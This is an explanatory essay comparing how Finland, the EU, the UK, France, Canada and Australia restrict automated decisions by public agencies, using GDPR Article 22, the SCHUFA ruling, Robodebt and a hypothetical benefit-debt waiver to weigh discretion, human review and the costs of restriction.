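Finland's general rules on automated decisions came into force in May 2023. *Automated decision-making*, by the pension insurer Varma, explains that they allow automation only where a decision does not require individual consideration. Hirvonen (2023) notes that they cover only rule-based systems, so Finland also restricts which technology can be used. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, passes cases that need individual assessment to an official and does not use learning AI for automated decisions. Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions.

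The Finnish rules also include safeguards. *Automated decision-making*, from Finland's legal register centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus), explains that the centre tells people when a system has decided their case and lets them seek a review of a refusal. The centre also issues a document for each kind of automated decision, setting out the grounds and the relevant law. But each agency judges in advance which facts would call for individual consideration, so it has considerable influence over the limits on its own automation.

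### Effect on the person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to companies and public bodies alike. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on someone, such as refusing a social benefit, or that affect the person in a similarly significant way. It allows these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if they are authorised by an EU or national law that includes suitable safeguards.

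Agencies normally rely on the last exception. Finnish Customs, for instance, describes the 2023 legislation as the legal basis for automating decisions despite the GDPR's prohibition. Under Article 22, a ministry therefore needs a law that provides safeguards before it can automate a public decision, but the article seldom prevents a parliament from passing one.

The EU's Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could deny having made a decision, and the lender could say it did not know how the score was calculated. The same reasoning could apply to a contractor that scores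 benefit claimants for a city.

In February 2025 the court added that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person. Rijo notes that an organisation claiming a trade secret must submit the claim to a regulator or court and cannot simply refuse to explain.

Regulators can impose large fines under Article 22, but enforcement can take years. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, reports a fine issued in October 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber had automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings. Uber has appealed.

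The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an agency can automate a significant decision without a special law. It must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

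Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An agency can use such data in a fully automated decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

### Meaningful human involvement

Article 22 and its British replacement both stop applying once a person takes a real part in the decision. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a token review is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data.

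The British act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", but it does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. If a model has already predicted whether a claimant will repay, an official who adds nothing to that prediction will presumably find it hard to show that their involvement was meaningful.

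The same act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An "approve" button would probably be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated, even if the officer pressed it every time. Ordinary agencies have to show that someone was meaningfully involved.

With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations stating that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. The regulations could rule out hurried approvals, or declare that a brief check is enough. The data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026.

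### The EU's unfinished amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The Commission's version would have replaced that right with a rule allowing such decisions under listed conditions. It would also have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

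National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted part of this. The campaign group EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's early compromise seemed to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also appears to word the article as a right again.

On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position. Talks can begin once the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). On 17 November, the German news page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned, so the existing Article 22 continues to apply.

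This dispute matters less for public agencies than for businesses, because agencies rarely decide on benefits or penalties under a contract. Both the existing article and the Commission's version allow national law to authorise automated decisions if that law provides safeguards.

### Technology

In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets agencies make some individual decisions solely by algorithm, relying on the conditions the law sets. Each such decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the person affected can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. An agency cannot use an algorithm alone if disclosing how it works would breach a protected secret, if the decision involves sensitive data, or if the agency is reviewing a challenge to an earlier decision.

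French agencies must also control the system and any changes to it well enough to explain, in detail and in an understandable form, how it was applied to the person's case. The Council concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

This still allows some models that learn from data. A model like Amsterdam's Smart Check learns from old cases but does not revise itself if its designers stop training it before use. The duty to explain is more demanding. An agency could show exactly how a points system reached a total, but it would struggle to do the same for a large language model. If the supplier could also replace the model without asking, the agency would not control the changes either.

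The French rule lets people find out which rules an agency applied to them. It does not require those rules to strike a good balance, so a fixed formula that gives hardship almost no weight could still comply with it.

### Risk

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal federal policy rather than a statute, has applied since 2019. Departments assess their own systems with a questionnaire that places each one at one of four levels, depending on how serious and lasting its effects could be. A system can decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

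The questionnaire adds up points, so it contains weights of its own. A system that scores between 51% and 75% of the possible impact points is at level III, which requires a human decision. If the department has taken enough precautions, such as consulting outsiders and testing for bias, the score falls by 15%. Whoever wrote the questionnaire therefore had to decide how many precautions make up for the absence of a person. A system at 55%, for example, would drop to level II, where a human decision is no longer required.

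The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Designers must enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The agency must choose overseers with suitable training and authority, but these rules don't require a person to decide each benefit case.

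These duties were due to apply from August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in June the Council gave final approval to amendments to the act. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, which includes benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as machinery. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to national authorities that were not ready.

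### Australia after Robodebt

Australian social security law already lets the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats the results as decisions of the department's head. The government accepted, at least in principle, the Robodebt commission's call for a consistent legal framework, and began consulting on its contents in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform will require agencies and many companies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of important decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make.

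This kind of disclosure covers recommendations as well as automated decisions. However, a claimant cannot learn from a general statement in a privacy policy whether a computer handled her case, or why the decision went against her.

A rule that only humans can decide may also hurt the person it is supposed to protect. In a 2018 Australian case, a taxpayer named Pintarich received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum by a set date. He paid, but the tax office later said it had not decided to waive the interest. A majority of the court agreed, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a conclusion. If the law had treated the letter as a decision, he could have relied on it.

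### One request to waive a debt

Australia's Social Security Act also lets the department waive a benefit debt if nobody caused it by knowingly giving false information and if special circumstances, "other than financial hardship alone", make a waiver desirable. Suppose a woman who was overpaid $2,400 asks for a waiver because a fire has destroyed her flat.

The agency could write a fixed rule that grants waivers to people with low incomes who have lost their homes, and refuses everyone else. It could train a model on past waivers and let it decide. Or it could show the model's recommendation to an official who always signs it. The table applies one law of each type and leaves aside others that might also apply.

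| Line drawn by | Fixed rule decides | Trained model decides | Official always signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion: Germany's section 35a | No | No | Outside the rule |
| Effect: UK | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, with safeguards | Still counts as automated if the signature is a formality |
| Technology: France | Yes, with notice and human review | Only if the agency controls changes and can explain the result | Outside the rule if the official really decides |
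| Risk: Canada | Only at levels I and II | Only at levels I and II | Covered at every level, but formally has a human decision-maker |

If the woman adds a doctor's letter about her burns, a French agency that uses it can no longer let an algorithm decide alone. A British agency can do so only with her explicit consent, or with legal authority and a substantial public interest. The answer under Section 35a stays the same, because the word "may" already rules out full automation.

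The German rule protects her from an automatic refusal, but it also stops the agency from automatically granting her waiver when the fire is on record and nobody doubts that she deserves it. Under the British rule, the agency can quickly grant the waiver or refuse it, and she would have to contest a refusal while looking for somewhere to live.

Another rule of English law would limit the agency even where data protection law does not. An authority with discretion can follow a policy, but it must be willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. In a case the House of Lords decided in 1970, the Board of Trade had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost just under £20 each. The court upheld the refusal because the board had been entitled to adopt a policy and had considered the company's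 arguments. A waiver system would probably be unlawful if it could not consider an unexpected argument and never referred applicants to a person who could.

### How bound is a "bound" decision?

Lawyers call a decision "bound" if the statute requires a particular result once certain conditions are met. A condition can be vague even when the result is fixed, so bound decisions are not always mechanical, although the discretion line treats them that way. German authorities, for example, must ban someone from running a business if the facts show that the person is "unreliable" and a ban is necessary to protect the public or the staff. Someone still has to decide whether three late tax returns and an old conviction make a person unreliable.

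German courts generally treat "unreliable" as a term with one right answer and review the authority's reading in full. The authority therefore has no margin of assessment, and a business ban would meet section 35a's second condition. The only remaining obstacle would be the lack of a law permitting automation. Parliament could pass one, but deciding whether someone is unreliable would be no easier. Section 35a thus partly reflects how authority is divided between agencies and courts, which is different from how much judgement a case needs.

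The Finnish test is better here because a vague term can require individual consideration even when the statute leaves no choice about the result. The test's weakness is that an agency eager to automate may convince itself that a list of ten conditions covers everything "unreliable" could mean.

A ban on automating discretion can also encourage governments to remove the discretion. The Dutch student grants system became almost fully automatic after a detailed new statute left officials little to decide. If a government could automate waivers only by replacing "special circumstances" with an income limit, it might well do so, though parliament would have to vote for the change. The woman whose flat burned down could then lose her claim.

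None of the four lines would clearly have prevented Robodebt. Calculating the debts involved no discretion. It used a fixed rule written by people, which the French approach allows and which would probably not count as AI under the EU's act. Article 22 would have applied, but a law with safeguards could have authorised the scheme. At Canada's higher levels, a person would have had to make the final decision, but that person could have used the same averaged income. Under every approach, a court or tribunal would still have had to find the debts unlawful, and the agency would have had to accept that finding.

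### A signature on every recommendation

The German and Finnish rules apply only to full automation, so an agency can avoid them by adding a person at the end of the process. PRH, Finland's patent and registration office, says that when its system prepares a draft and an officer handles the case, this is not automated decision-making under the act. That is sensible if the officer reads the file, but the same description would cover an officer who signed drafts too quickly to review them.

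The SCHUFA ruling narrows this gap in the EU. If officials rely heavily on a score, producing it may already be an automated decision, even if an official signs the final letter. In SCHUFA, a low score led the lender to refuse in almost all cases. The ruling gives less guidance about an office that departs from its software's advice one time in ten. That rate alone would not show whether officials review the advice carefully, since careless officials can also reject good advice.

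A court can learn more from how the office works. If an official had 20 seconds for a waiver request and could not open the attachments, they could not have considered whether a fire was a special circumstance. An agency can fake human involvement by telling staff to overturn a few recommendations each week. Records of what officials read and why they agreed would be harder to fake than these disagreements, although a language model could now write plausible reasons for every file.

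Canada's directive avoids part of the problem because it also covers systems that only assist officials. A department that has an official sign off on a system's output must still assess the system, test it and tell people about it. At the higher impact levels, however, the department can comply by having an official make the final decision, and the directive cannot ensure that the official thinks about that decision.

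### The case against restriction

Human decisions cost money and take time. If officials spent five minutes on each of the about 9.9 million Dutch tax returns that computers settle every year, they would need 825,000 hours, or the full working year of about 500 people. Hardly anyone would benefit from having a person check the arithmetic.

Delay is more serious when people are in need. Suppose an agency receives 60,000 waiver requests a year, and an official can properly consider six a day, or 1,320 a year. The agency needs about 45 officials. If it has only 30, more than 20,000 requests go unanswered in the first year, while the agency keeps taking money from people who may deserve a waiver. The law can reduce this harm by suspending collection until an official decides the request. The agency, rather than the applicant, would then go without the money during the delay, though some people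 might apply just to gain time.

Officials also treat similar people differently, as American disability claims and the placement of homeless households in St. Louis suggest. A ban on automation preserves the chance of a sympathetic hearing, but it also lets officials favour the applicants they find more sympathetic. This objection is strong where the relevant facts are simple and on record. It is weaker for the waiver, because the statute exists for circumstances that a system's designers did not foresee, and a system that treats everyone alike has to ignore them.

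One compromise is to automate the grants and leave refusals to people. If 40,000 of the 60,000 requests plainly deserved a waiver, the agency would need about 15 officials to handle the rest, compared with 45 for all of them. The right in Finland to have an automated refusal reviewed reflects a similar concern with decisions that go against people. Section 35a would not allow the compromise, because granting a waiver also involves discretion.

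Automatic grants carry risks too. Nobody appeals against a waiver they should not have received, so mistakes in claimants' favour could continue unnoticed. Officials might also assume that anyone the system had not approved was undeserving. The agency could send officials some cases the system would have approved, without marking them, to see whether officials grant them too. It would also have to decide which requests are clear enough to grant without human review. For a discretionary waiver, that is a policy choice about how much hardship, and of what kind, should justify a grant.
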